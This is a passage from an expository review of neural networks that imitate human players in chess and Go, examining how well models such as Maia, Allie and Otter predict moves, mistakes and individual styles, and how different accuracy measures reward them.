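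For each player in a game, Kuboki and colleagues computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that a policy gave to the moves the player made:

GM_j = (p_{j,1} × p_{j,2} × … × p_{j,k})^(1/k)

where p_{j,i} is the probability that the policy for level j gave to the player's ith move, and k is the number of moves. They did this for ten ranks of KataGo's human network, from 10 kyu to 9 dan, and for all nine Maia networks in chess. They added a strength score from an earlier estimator by Chen and colleagues, and some statistics on how much each move lost according to a strong program. A model built from decision trees then learned to predict the player's rank group from these numbers. There were eleven groups in Go, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan, and eight in chess, each 200 points wide, from 1000 to 2599. Guessing would be right 9% of the time in Go and 12.5% in chess.

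| Features used | Go, 1 game | Go, 10 games | Go, 20 games | Chess, 1 game | Chess, 10 games | Chess, 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5% | 79.6% | 91.7% | 32.2% | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| All except the imitation policies | 32.3% | 73.0% | 86.4% | 28.3% | 69.5% | 82.2% |
| All except the strength score | 34.4% | 73.5% | 87.7% | 27.5% | 63.7% | 78.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 33.7% | 71.4% | 83.8% | 31.8% | 66.5% | 79.5% |

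The policies add four to seven points to an estimator that already works well. Chen and colleagues designed the strength score for this task, but without it the other features still beat their method in Go and come close to it in chess. Removing the statistics on lost points from the full set makes little difference.

A smaller chess experiment tested the policies without any other features. With 20 games, the estimator identified the right group 13.8% of the time using only Maia 1500, hardly better than guessing, 33.0% using only Maia 1900, and 65.1% using both. The single-peaked curves probably explain the jump. Maia 1500 gives fairly low probabilities to the moves of players well below or well above its level, so a low probability could mean either. With only Maia 1500, the estimator put nearly everyone in the middle groups. Adding Maia 1900's probabilities distinguishes the two cases,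 but only if the two networks differ in a way that follows real differences in strength.

This evidence is weaker than a direct test because the estimator's numbers were matched to ranks using players whose ranks were known. The estimator would work just as well if the policy labeled 3 dan played like a 1-dan player, as long as the policies were in the right order of strength.

The accuracies in the table are also higher than the method achieves for a single player, because each set of 20 games came from 20 randomly chosen entries in a rank group, usually by different players. When Kuboki and colleagues instead used 15 games by one person, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 63.2% in Go and from 78.1% to 60.4% in chess, though the estimate was within one rank group of the correct one at least 96% of the time. Part of the drop occurs because one player's rating can be near the edge of a group, while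 the average of several players' ratings is usually near the middle. Fifteen random players from the 1600–1799 group average about 1700, but one player may be rated 1610. The rest comes from personal style, which averages out across a group but not within one person's games.

### Where conditioning is weakest

Conditioning works worst for the strongest players. In Go, Kuboki and colleagues found that the 5-dan and 7-dan policies gave almost the same average probability to the moves of 8-dan and 9-dan players. The 2-kyu and 1-dan policies separated the two groups clearly, and the 1-dan policy gave 9-dan moves a lower probability than 8-dan moves. So the network distinguishes the top ranks mostly by how much their moves differ from those of weaker players.

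In chess, Maia-2 has one band for everyone rated 2000 or above, so a strong club player and the world champion get the same vector. *Matilda* compared Maia-2 with the largest Maia-3 on the same rapid games. Maia-3 was 3.4 percentage points more accurate for players rated 900 to 1200 and 9.2 points more accurate for those rated 2500 to 2800. Between 2100 and 2800, Maia-2's accuracy barely changed, from 51.8% to 52.0%, while Maia-3's rose from 58.8% to 61.2%. The single band is probably one cause, but Maia-3 also has a better network and takes the earlier moves of the game as input.

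Maia-3 has a similar problem at high ratings. Monroe and colleagues balanced its training games across twenty 100-point bins from 600 to 2600, with one more bin for everything below and one for everything above. All play above 2600 therefore counts for no more than a single 100-point bin, and most of the line toward the strong vector is extrapolation. *Matilda* raised both players' ratings from 2400 to 3200 in three fixed positions. The predictions changed only slightly in the opening and endgame positions, but in the middlegame position the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The training data provide little support for such a large swing, though three positions are too few to show how common such swings are.

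Game records at the highest ratings may also be contaminated. *Matilda* found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up 12% to 42% of raw samples rated 2800 to 2900, and at least 76% of those above 3000. Monroe and colleagues do not mention removing such accounts, so Maia-3 may have learned some of its play at these ratings from engines. That can't fully explain its lower accuracy there, because Maia-3 also does worse above 2800 in *Matilda*'s tests, which exclude those accounts. Test data are also scarce. The Allie test set has only 205 positions rated above 2850, which leaves a margin of error of more than seven percentage points, and Monroe and colleagues had to add newer games to measure accuracy at both ends of the rating scale.

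Games between players of very different ratings are the other weak spot. Even after balancing, Maia-2 learned from about 170,000 games between players in the 1100s and players in the 1900s, compared with 4.7 million for each pairing of players in the same rating range. Tang and colleagues left the rarest pairings out of their cross-skill test, so it includes no games between a player in the 1100s and an opponent rated 1500 or higher. Maia-3's balancing does not address the problem, because it sorts games by the average of the two ratings. A game between a 1000 and a 2000 counts as a 1500 game, like the far more numerous games between two 1500s.

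## Matching the whole spread of moves, including the mistakes

Distributional fidelity is how closely a model's probabilities for all moves match the frequencies with which people choose them. Top-move accuracy doesn't measure this. It matters most when a program plays by drawing moves at random from its probabilities, as Allie did on Lichess, because over enough games the program will play every move it gives some probability, including terrible ones.

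### What the different scores reward

Suppose that in some position 60% of players choose move A, 30% choose B, 9% choose C and 1% choose D. Three models all put A first, so all three match 60% of the players' moves:

| Model | Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Expected accuracy | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01 | 45.8% | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Overconfident | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 58.6% | 1.86 | 6.4 |
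| Hesitant | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.01 | 33.2% | 1.13 | 3.1 |

The loss is the cross-entropy that imitation training lowers, which is the negative log-likelihood per move. Over 100 moves in positions like this one, the exact copy gives the players' choices a probability about 10^40 times higher than the overconfident model does. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicts people as well as if it had narrowed each choice to four equally likely moves.

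Expected accuracy is the ordinary average of the probabilities p₁ to p_N that the model gave to the moves people played, so it barely registers a very small one. Perplexity depends on their product, which one tiny factor can ruin:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to nine out of ten human moves and 0.01 to the tenth. Its expected accuracy is 45.1% and its perplexity is 3.0. If the tenth probability falls to 0.0001, expected accuracy drops only to 45.0%, but perplexity rises to 4.7. Expected accuracy therefore rewards confidence in the most likely move, while perplexity penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to moves people play.

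Top-5 accuracy is the share of positions in which the human's move is among the model's five most probable. It depends only on the order of the moves, so a model can score well by finding the plausible candidates, however it divides the probability among them. All three models above score 100%.

A model is calibrated if people play the moves it rates at 10% about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose two equally common positions have two moves each, and 90% of players choose the first move in one position while 10% choose it in the other. A model that gives every move 50% is perfectly calibrated, although it makes the same prediction for both positions.

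### What the papers measured

The broadest comparison comes from *UniMaia*, which gives both top-move and expected accuracy for six models on Allie's benchmark:

| Model | Human moves matched | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leela (not trained on human games) | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 50.4% | 38.2% |
| Maia-2, blitz version | 52.3% | 41.0% |
| UniMaia with extra training on time | 54.7% | 43.8% |
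| UniMaia | 55.5% | 42.2% |
| Allie | 56.4% | 44.1% |

Maia-2 leads Maia by 1.9 points on top-move accuracy and 2.9 on expected accuracy, so top-move accuracy understates its improvement. Allie and the time-trained UniMaia are 1.7 points apart on top-move accuracy but almost level on expected accuracy. On a set of rapid games, the time-trained UniMaia trails Allie by 1.1 points on top-move accuracy but leads by 0.7 on expected accuracy. *UniMaia* suggests that training on time improved the model's calibration. It may have, but expected accuracy can't show this, because that measure also rises when a model becomes more confident in its favorite moves.

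Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 had an average perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for Maia 1900, 5.26 for Maia 1500 and 5.54 for Maia 1100. (They give these figures in bits, but a loss of 4.07 bits would be a perplexity of about 17, which is implausibly bad for a model that matches half of human moves.) The loss per move falls from about 1.54 nats for Maia 1900 to 1.40 for Maia-2. Over 40 moves, Maia-2 therefore gives the players' choices roughly 250 times the probability that Maia 1900 does.

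Among players rated below 1600, Maia 1900 had a perplexity of 4.44 and Maia 1100 had 5.05, so the network trained on much stronger players surprisingly had the better likelihood. Maia 1100 was three points ahead on top-move accuracy. The two tests used different positions, which may explain some of the reversal. Maia 1100 may also be too confident, giving very low probabilities to moves that weak players do make. Either way, the best network for predicting a weak player's most likely move may not be the best one for simulating that player.

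Otter's top-5 accuracy is 90.95% overall, ranging from 86.1% for players rated below 1100 to 92.9% for those rated 1900 to 1999. The measure is quite forgiving. Kumar S also tested a stripped-down Otter that received only the position and the players' ratings. It was 7.6 points less accurate than the full model when only its top move counted, but only 3.8 points less accurate on top-5, where it still reached 87.2%. Top-5 accuracy depends only on how a model ranks the moves, so the full model's higher score doesn't confirm, as Kumar S says it does, that its probabilities are better calibrated. Sharpening or flattening all of Otter's probabilities would change its calibration but leave the order of the moves, and therefore its top-5 score, the same.

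Calibration for moves is largely missing from this research. Tang and colleagues plot calibration for Maia-2, but only for its predictions of who will win the game. Zhang and colleagues use "skill calibration" to mean whether Allie scores about 50% against opponents of each strength.

Several papers score move prediction by top-move accuracy alone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did this for Maia, and Monroe and colleagues do it in their main comparison for Maia-3. Zhang and colleagues plot Allie's loss during training but score its predictions in the test games by top-move accuracy. The headline results for the model with the highest top-move accuracy therefore don't measure the rest of its distribution.

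### How well the models predict mistakes

Mistakes are a natural place to look for errors in the copies. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted human moves by how much they hurt the player's chance of winning. They had Stockfish evaluate positions to a depth of 15 plies, then converted each evaluation into a chance of winning based on how often players with that evaluation had gone on to win. The harm done by a move is the chance of winning after the best move minus the chance after the move played.

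All the models were less accurate at predicting worse moves. Nearly every Maia network was more accurate than every version of Leela at nearly every level of move quality, including large blunders. Tang and colleagues repeated the test and found that Maia-2 was more accurate than the Maia networks over most of the range.

Even a perfect copy's top choice would miss every blunder that isn't the most common move in its position, so the fall in accuracy is not itself a sign of bad copying. For mistakes, the probabilities a model gives to each move are more informative than its top choice.

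Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and Maia 1900 gave to the moves people played. Maia-2 usually gave them higher probabilities, and its advantage was larger for blunders (moves that cost at least 10 percentage points of winning chances) and errors (5 to 10 points) than for the best moves. Some of this advantage may arise because Maia 1900 was trained on games by players who blunder less often than weaker players do, while Maia-2 receives each player's rating.

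A more direct test would be to add up the probabilities a model gives to all the blunders in each position and compare the average with how often people blunder. Kumar S writes that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders because rare events have little weight in training, and that all earlier human chess models share the problem, but gives no figures. The claim is clearly true of Otter's top choices, which are by design the moves to which it gives the highest probability, but it need not be true of the probabilities themselves. Cross-entropy is lowest when every move's probability equals its frequency, so a blunder that 10% of players make should end up with a probability of about 10% if the network can recognize the situation.

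McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, but not which move they would choose. They used the roughly one-tenth of Lichess games that already had Stockfish evaluations and left out very fast play, as they had for Maia. Blunders are far rarer than other moves, so they discarded most non-blunders, leaving 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves for training. The test set had 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right half the time.

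| Method | Position only | Position and game information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a collection of decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Network with three fully connected layers | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Convolutional network with six blocks | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The game information included the players' ratings, the share of time each had left and Stockfish's evaluation. A score of 71.7% is well above chance, but the network would be unreliable at warning of blunders in real games. If players blundered in 10% of positions, and the network were right 71.7% of the time both when a blunder followed and when one didn't, only about 22% of its warnings would precede a blunder.

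McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg briefly report that they also tried to predict blunders with the Maia networks, and that the specialized networks did far better. If Maia's probabilities were accurate for bad moves as well as good ones, adding up the probabilities of the losing moves should predict blunders well. Maia's weaker result is some evidence that they are not accurate for both, though the specialized networks were trained directly to predict blunders, and the best of them also received the clock and Stockfish's evaluation.

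In a second experiment, they used the positions that had come up more than ten times and predicted whether more than 10% of the players who reached each one had blundered. Their best network was right 76.9% of the time, and they suggest that grouping the decisions reduces noise. The labels are still noisy, though. In a position with 11 recorded games, two blunders are enough to pass the 10% mark, so the position will get the wrong label about one time in ten if its true blunder rate is 5%, and about one time in three if it is 20%. Even a program that knew the true rates would score well below 100%.

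### Rare types of move

Zhang and colleagues broke down Allie's accuracy by four special types of move. In castling, the king and a rook move together. En passant is a pawn capture available for only one turn. Promotion turns a pawn that reaches the far end of the board into a stronger piece. A threefold repetition produces the same position for the third time and lets a player claim a draw.

| Human's move | Allie | Maia | GPT-3.5 |
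|---|---|---|---|
| Castling | 74.3 ± 0.5% | 73.3 ± 0.6% | 72.4 ± 0.6% |
| En passant | 70.4 ± 4.1% | 67.7 ± 4.2% | 71.4 ± 4.0% |
| Promotion | 86.9 ± 1.7% | 85.1 ± 1.8% | 86.0 ± 1.7% |
| Threefold repetition | 92.0 ± 4.6% | 87.0 ± 5.7% | 92.8 ± 4.4% |

All three models do much better on these moves than on moves in general, where Allie matches the human's move 55.7% of the time. The margins of error imply that the 884,049 test positions contain roughly 30,000 castling moves, 1,500 promotions, 500 en passant captures and 130 repetitions. The test can't reliably rank the models on any of these except castling. It also counts only the positions in which the human made the special move, so a program that castled at every opportunity would score 100% on castling.

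Some moves, such as pawn promotions, are uncommon mainly because few positions allow them. Promotions are easy to predict because most players promote when they can. Other moves are uncommon because players rarely choose them even when they are available, such as needlessly leaving a queen where a pawn can take it. These moves make up the tail of the distribution and are much harder to test.

### Why the tail is the least tested part

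The usual scores barely change when a model misjudges rare moves. Suppose one player in 1,000 makes a particular losing move and the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000, a hundredfold underestimate. If the model's other probabilities are in the right proportions, the error adds only 0.0036 nats to its average loss in that position. The gap in average loss between Maia 1900 and Maia-2 is nearly 40 times as large. Top-move accuracy doesn't change, and expected accuracy changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

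Measuring how often people play a rare move in a given position takes thousands of games. Suppose we want to know whether 0.1% or 0.5% of players choose some move. In about 1,850 games that reach the position, we would expect to see it 1.85 times if the rate is 0.1% and 9.25 times if it is 0.5%. If we conclude that the rate is 0.5% whenever the move appears at least five times, we will be wrong about 4% of the time when the true rate is 0.1% and about 5% of the time when it is 0.5%. Reducing both error rates to 1% takes about 3,500 games, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 16,000, even with 5% error rates. The games must come from players of similar strength, because rare mistakes depend heavily on skill, so testing nine rating bands would take nine times as many.

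Few positions come close to these numbers, since most never recur even ten times. In ten games that reach a position, a move that 0.5% of players choose there has only a 5% chance of appearing.

The practical alternative is to pool positions by taking every move to which a model gave a probability of about 0.1% and counting how often people played those moves. If the Allie test set had ten such moves per position, the pool would contain nearly 9 million cases, and a calibrated model would imply that people played about 8,800 of them. That is enough to check the average precisely, but the average can hide large errors. If half of the moves each had a 0.2% chance of being played and the other half had no chance, the average would still be 0.1%.

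Illegal moves are the one group whose true frequency we know exactly, because it is zero. Programs usually screen them out before choosing a move, but Zhang and colleagues measured how much total probability Allie gave them. It was 0.2% both in positions from human games and in games of random legal moves. In random games with the king in check, where few moves are legal, it rose to 4.1%, and Allie's top choice was illegal 3.4% of the time. In unfamiliar positions like these, legal moves that no person would consider could also get too much probability, but the rules of chess can't be used to identify them.

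Small errors of this kind matter once a program plays whole games. Suppose a model copies people perfectly except that it shifts 1% of its probability to senseless legal moves. Its loss rises by 0.01 nats per move, which would be easy to miss when comparing models. But if it samples 40 moves in a game, it will play at least one senseless move in about a third of its games.

One Lichess player rated 2038, who faced the version of Allie that draws its moves at random, wrote that Allie's loss of a piece seemed to "come out of nowhere" and was not a missed tactic. A player rated 1139, who faced the version that always plays its most probable move, said that, unlike a weakened Stockfish, it did not give up its queen for no reason. But another opponent of the random version thought it made mistakes just as a human does. All of them knew they were playing a program. Zhang and colleagues also report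 repeated complaints about blunders late in the game, although Allie's move-matching accuracy is higher in that phase. These findings are compatible because the accuracy score is based only on Allie's most probable move, while the random version can lose an endgame by playing one improbable move.

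## What the imitator is not told: earlier moves, the clock and the player's identity

An imitator can miss a human's move because it has learned the wrong probabilities, even though its input contains everything it needs. Better training reduces these errors. The imitator can also miss a move because the player was responding to something outside its input, such as a plan from five moves ago, a clock that is running out or a long-standing habit. Only more input reduces errors of this kind.

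The cross-entropy loss splits along the same lines. Write x for what the model receives, z for what it doesn't receive, a for the move, p for the players' true probabilities and q for the model's. Then

average loss = E[KL(p(a|x) ‖ q(a|x))] + I(a; z | x) + H(a | x, z)

The first term is the error from faulty learning, measured as the distance between the model and the best possible prediction from x. The second, called mutual information, is how much z would help a predictor that already has x. The third is an entropy, the uncertainty that remains when both x and z are known.

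In the position discussed earlier, 50 players in 100 choose A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C, because half of them split 80/10/10 and the other half 20/50/30. A slightly mistrained model that gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a loss of 1.06 nats. Of this, 0.03 comes from faulty learning and 0.20 from not knowing which half the player belongs to. The other 0.83 is randomness within each half, which neither better training nor knowing the player's group would remove.

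Experiments can't separate the terms so neatly. A new input may help a poorly trained network by making explicit something it could have worked out from the old input. The gain from adding an input can therefore overstate how much information was missing.

### Earlier moves

The earlier moves of a chess game hardly matter for perfect play. The best move depends only on the position, whose turn it is, the remaining castling and en passant rights, and the counts toward a draw by repetition or by fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

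A person's next move can depend on how the position arose. Suppose two games reach the same position, with White's queen and knight near the black king. In one game, White has spent the last three moves bringing them there to attack. In the other, they retreated there after an attack elsewhere failed. The first player is more likely to continue with a sacrifice near the king, whether or not it is sound. Monroe and colleagues argue for including past positions because players form plans and reveal weaknesses, and their earlier actions may make their later ones predictable.

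A player's earlier moves also give evidence of their strength. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, trained seven simple models, one for each rating group, that predict a move from the previous four and have no representation of the board. They then assigned each game to the group whose model gave its moves the highest probability. Using only the first 16 plies, this method put 31.7% of games in the right group, against 14.3% for guessing. Modern imitators already receive the players' ratings, so earlier moves help them only by adding information that the ratings lack.

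Earlier moves helped Maia-3 only modestly. Its 5-million-parameter version gained 1.4 points from the seven previous positions, with the largest gains among weak players, and did no better with 31. This fits better with the idea that recent moves show what the player is doing at the moment than with Monroe and colleagues' suggestion that history helps by providing information about the player. If that were the main effect, 31 positions should help more than seven, because a player's style shows over many moves. It may also be that such a small network can't use a longer history.

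Otter's results suggest a much larger effect. The model builds on Maia-2's method of adding rating information to the queries of its attention layers. Convolutional layers turn the board into 64 tokens, one for each square, and a small transformer turns the last 20 moves into a vector for each move and a summary of them all. The network joins the summary to vectors for the two players' rating bands, the game format and the clock, forming a single vector of 640 numbers. In the next layer, the squares attend to the earlier moves, and the 640 numbers shift the squares' queries, so the ratings and the clock affect how much weight each earlier move gets. In four more attention layers, the squares attend to one another, with the same shift.

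Kumar S tested three versions of a model on the same 1.1 million positions. The version given only the board and the ratings matched 47.61% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.85%, and the full model, which also includes the clock, matched 55.23%. Kumar S concludes from the 5.24-point gain from adding earlier moves that treating each position in isolation is the main limit on models like Maia-2.

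This conclusion is probably too strong. Otter's stripped-down version scored 5.6 points below the score reported in Maia-2's own paper, although Maia-2 also receives only the board and the ratings. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that the stripped-down version learned much less from the position than it could have. Results for Maia-3 also cast doubt on the conclusion. Without any history, its 5-million-parameter version scored two points higher than Maia-2 on the Allie test set, so the better network raised the score there more than the history that Monroe and colleagues added afterwards.

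In the first ten plies, Otter's full model beat the stripped-down one by 12.6 points (52.1% against 39.5%), more than in any other phase. Kumar S takes this as evidence that the network can recognize a player's opening preferences from very few moves. But there is no history before the first move, and for the next few plies the board shows almost exactly which moves the players have made, while the clocks are still nearly full. A well-trained network should gain little from the extra inputs here, so most of the 12.6 points probably come from repairing faulty learning. Without those plies, the total gain from history and clock falls from 7.6 points to about 6.7.

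Kumar S also shortened the history given to Otter at test time. The full model scored 54.03% with the last five moves, 54.95% with ten and 55.23% with twenty. As in Maia-3, the most recent moves provide most of the benefit. However, Otter's combined gain from history and clock is nearly the same in every rating bracket, between 7.2 and 8.0 points, while Maia-3's gain from history is concentrated among weak players. Otter comes from a single-author preprint with its own test set. The Maia-3 comparison is better controlled, so its 1.4 points are the safer estimate of what earlier moves add to a well-trained model, although McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put the figure for the original Maia at about 3.

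### The clock

A player with ten seconds left can't calculate as well as one with five minutes, so a model that imitates players without data on their remaining time has to average over how they play in all such situations. Kumar S writes that blunders become much more frequent under time pressure and that players turn to forcing moves, such as checks and captures, which leave the opponent few replies. He also cites a study of professional players by Johannes Carow and Niklas Witzig, which found that players short of time generally prefer safer moves but take more risks when they are losing.

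Adding inputs for the clock and the game format together gained Otter 2.38 points on top of history, ranging from 2.06 for players rated below 1100 to 2.54 for those rated 1600 to 1699. This gain is hard to interpret because the paper describes both inputs inconsistently. In one place the two clock numbers are the shares of time that each player has left, and in another they are the mover's share and the extra seconds the player gains per move. The format is either one of five kinds of rapid game or one of bullet, blitz, rapid, classical and other. If the second description of the format is right, every game in Otter's data falls into the same category, and the whole gain comes from the clock.

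McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's blunder predictor doesn't settle the matter either, because they gave it the time left together with the ratings and Stockfish's evaluation.

Most imitators have little chance to learn how people play in time trouble. Monroe and colleagues excluded positions with under 30 seconds on the clock from Maia-3's training games and tests. Maia-3 also receives only the positions and the ratings as input, not the clock, so it can't distinguish a player with three minutes left from one with 35 seconds. A program built this way will play the last seconds of a blitz game as if the player had time to think.

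Allie, by contrast, predicts how long a player will think. Zhang and colleagues trained it to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual thinking time, in seconds, for each move. On human games, its predictions correlate with the real times at 0.697, so they account for about half of the variation (0.697² ≈ 0.49). Allie's input includes the time control and all the earlier moves, but not how much time the player has left.

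Allie tends to predict shorter times than players take, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to players making most blitz moves in under five seconds. A program that is trained on squared error and waits for its predicted time will also move more regularly than a person, even if its average is perfect. Suppose that in some kind of position players move after 2 seconds nine times in ten and after 30 seconds the tenth time. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 4.8 seconds, which no player takes. Some of Allie's opponents on Lichess complained that it thought for a long time when only one move made sense.

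Allie also learned when to resign. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. With about 49 test positions per game, that 0.1% could mean that Allie resigns too early in as many as one game in 20.

### Why a typical 1500 player may not exist

The rating is the only thing most imitators know about a player. A model of players rated 1500 learns their average policy,

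p(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) pᵢ(a | s)

where pᵢ is the policy of player i and wᵢ(s) is that player's share of all the times the group has reached position s. As with the two ways of recapturing on c6, that average can be a policy that nobody follows.

Suppose half of all players rated 1500 always open with the king's pawn and the other half always open with the queen's pawn. A perfect copy of the group uses each opening in half its games, so it has only a 1 in 512 chance of opening the same way in all of ten games as White. Every real player in the group would do so. Measures that score one move at a time can't detect this difference, because the copy's probabilities match the group's exactly.

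The same thing can happen within a game. Suppose half the players take every chance to attack and the other half never attack. In a game with five such chances, a copy that attacks at random half the time will mix attacks and refusals in 30 games out of 32 on average, which no real player in the group ever does. Giving the copy the earlier moves helps, because one attack is then enough to identify the player as aggressive. But the history starts again with each game, so the copy can still switch styles from one game to the next. To play consistently across games, it also needs to be told which player it is copying.

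### Recognizing a player from the moves

How much this matters depends on how different players of the same strength are. Two papers tested for such differences by trying to identify players from their moves, a task called behavioral stylometry.

McIlroy-Young and Wang (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a transformer to identify players from their games. Given 100 games labeled by player, it picked the right player from thousands of candidates 98% of the time. It also worked on grandmasters, even though it was trained only on amateurs' games.

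McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, instead used move predictors to identify players. They built a personal copy of Maia for each of 400 Lichess players. To work out who had played a set of games, they ran every copy on those games and named the player whose copy predicted the most moves. The table shows how often the first guess was right. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

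| Games | All moves | Without the first 10 plies | Without the first 30 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

A small edge in accuracy is enough to identify a player because it adds up over many moves. A personal copy matches about 55% of its own player's moves and about 50% of another player's. A hundred games contain perhaps 4,000 moves by the player, so the right copy should predict about 200 more of them correctly than each wrong copy. If the moves were independent, chance would typically shift that lead by only about 45.

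Much of what distinguishes players is how they open. Players are recognized 81% of the time from the moves after the tenth ply in 30 games, but only 55% of the time from the moves after the 30th ply in 100 games, even though the second set contains more moves if the games are of ordinary length. That is still more than 200 times better than guessing, so style persists into positions that the player has never faced before.

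A player's style involves more than how often they go wrong. A simple classifier that used only the size of each player's mistakes, as measured by an engine, was right at most 1.4% of the time. When the researchers gave the personal copies only moves that had lowered the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points, recognition from 100 games rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. The increase is too small to confirm the paper's suggestion that mistakes are more distinctive than other moves, but players clearly have their own ways of going wrong.

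### Copying one person

McIlroy-Young and colleagues made each personal copy by fine-tuning the Maia network for 1900-rated players, which means they continued training it on one player's games. They let the training adjust every layer because keeping some fixed gave worse results. The choice of starting network made little difference, even for much weaker players. They trained on 80% of each player's games and tested on games held back from training.

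| Player's games | Nearest Maia | Personal copy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

The paper's reported gain of 4 to 5 points is for players with at least 20,000 games. Personal copies start to outperform the ordinary network at around 5,000 games. With 1,000 they do worse, probably because they learn chance patterns from so few games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that 5,000 games take a typical person about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. At the same pace, 20,000 games would take about 4,000 hours. Early attempts to copy grandmasters did not produce similar gains.

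Memory doesn't explain the personal copies' improvement over Maia, because they stayed ahead throughout the game and only 0.02% of the positions at ply 30 had appeared in the player's training games. But their advantage is far larger in the opening. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report an average perplexity of 0.92 for the personal copies against 2.40 for Maia 1900 on opening positions, and 1.95 against 2.15 on the rest. A perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these numbers are almost certainly average losses. On that reading, the personal copies' loss is about 62% lower than Maia's in the opening and about 9% lower afterwards.

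Tang and colleagues tried to get similar gains from far fewer games. Their method, Maia4All, starts from Maia-2 and replaces its eleven rating-band vectors, each 128 numbers long, with one vector per player.

1. In the first stage, they choose the most active players in each band as "prototypes" and give each one a vector, which starts as a copy of the band's vector. They then train the vectors and the whole network on the prototypes' games. This makes the network more responsive to differences between individuals.
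2. In the second stage, they freeze the network. For a new player, a separate network looks at the player's moves and estimates which prototypes they most resemble. A weighted average of the closest prototypes' vectors becomes the new player's starting vector, and training on the player's own games then adjusts those 128 numbers alone.

Matching is easier than predicting moves because the matching network only has to choose from a fixed list of players. Given about 20 games, it picks the right person from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time.

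Tang and colleagues tested the method on 110 players who were not prototypes, ten from each band, using blitz games from 2023. The table shows the share of these players' moves that the method matched, for different numbers of available games per player.

| Model | 20 games | 50 games | 200 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, rating only | 51.46% | 51.46% | 51.46% | 51.46% |
| Maia-2 with a personal vector, no first stage | 51.89% | 51.93% | 51.96% | 51.95% |
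| Maia4All, starting from the band's vector | 52.49% | 52.79% | 52.98% | 53.08% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.22% | 53.34% | 53.48% | 53.65% |

With 20 games Maia4All gains 1.8 points, as much as the earlier method gained with 5,000, so Tang and colleagues describe it as 250 times more data-efficient. The comparison is a little generous to Maia4All. The two methods had different starting models and test players, and Maia4All first needs the prototypes, with around 2,500 games each according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026). The prototypes only have to be built once, though, and after that a newcomer needs just a few hours of play. Tang and colleagues also simulated new players by shortening the records of active ones, who may have more settled habits than real newcomers.

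Most of the gain comes from the last step, training on the player's own moves. Before it, the prototype average matches 51.67% of moves, barely more than Maia-2. The band's vector does worse in the retrained network (50.08%) than in the original, so the first stage made the network better at imitating individuals and worse at imitating an average player. The personal Maia copies show the same trade-off, since they predict other people's moves less accurately than the ordinary Maia does.

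Neither Maia-2 nor Maia4All receives earlier moves, so some of what Maia4All learns about a player might also be visible in the game so far. *Matilda* measured what identity adds to a system built on Maia-3, which does receive earlier moves. Adding a vector of 32 numbers for each of 3,922 players rated 1000 to 2500 lowered the average loss by 1.1%. The reduction grew from 0.3% for the strongest of these players to 1.4% for the weakest, which *Matilda* attributes to the wider range of reasonable moves at lower levels. For blitz players rated above 3000, adding identity raised accuracy by 0.2 points.

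These gains are far smaller than the 9% that the personal Maia copies achieved outside the opening. The fine-tuned Maia networks take an input the same size as Leela's, which holds the seven previous positions, so earlier moves may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. A more likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusts a whole network on thousands of games, while *Matilda* adjusts 32 numbers on about 1,250 moves per player. So few numbers can hold a player's general tendency but not a whole opening repertoire.

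### How much remains unexplained

To make the experiments comparable, the table shows the share of a model's misses that each change removed. The last row is for comparison and shows the effect of a larger network with no added information.

| Change | Model | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven previous positions | Maia-3, 5M parameters | 3% |
| Last 20 moves | Otter | 10% |
| Clock and game format | Otter with history | 5% |
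| 20 of the player's games | Maia4All | 4% |
| 5,000 of the player's games | Fine-tuned Maia | 4% |
| 40,000 of the player's games | Fine-tuned Maia | 11% |
| About 16 times the parameters | Maia-3 | 4% |

No single input removes more than about a tenth of the misses, and the gains can't simply be added, because a player's earlier moves and identity carry some of the same information. Even if Otter's gains from history and the clock and the largest gain from fine-tuning did add up, the total of 12.8 points would only raise Otter's stripped-down version from 47.6% to about 60%, and about four in ten human moves would still differ from the model's first choice.

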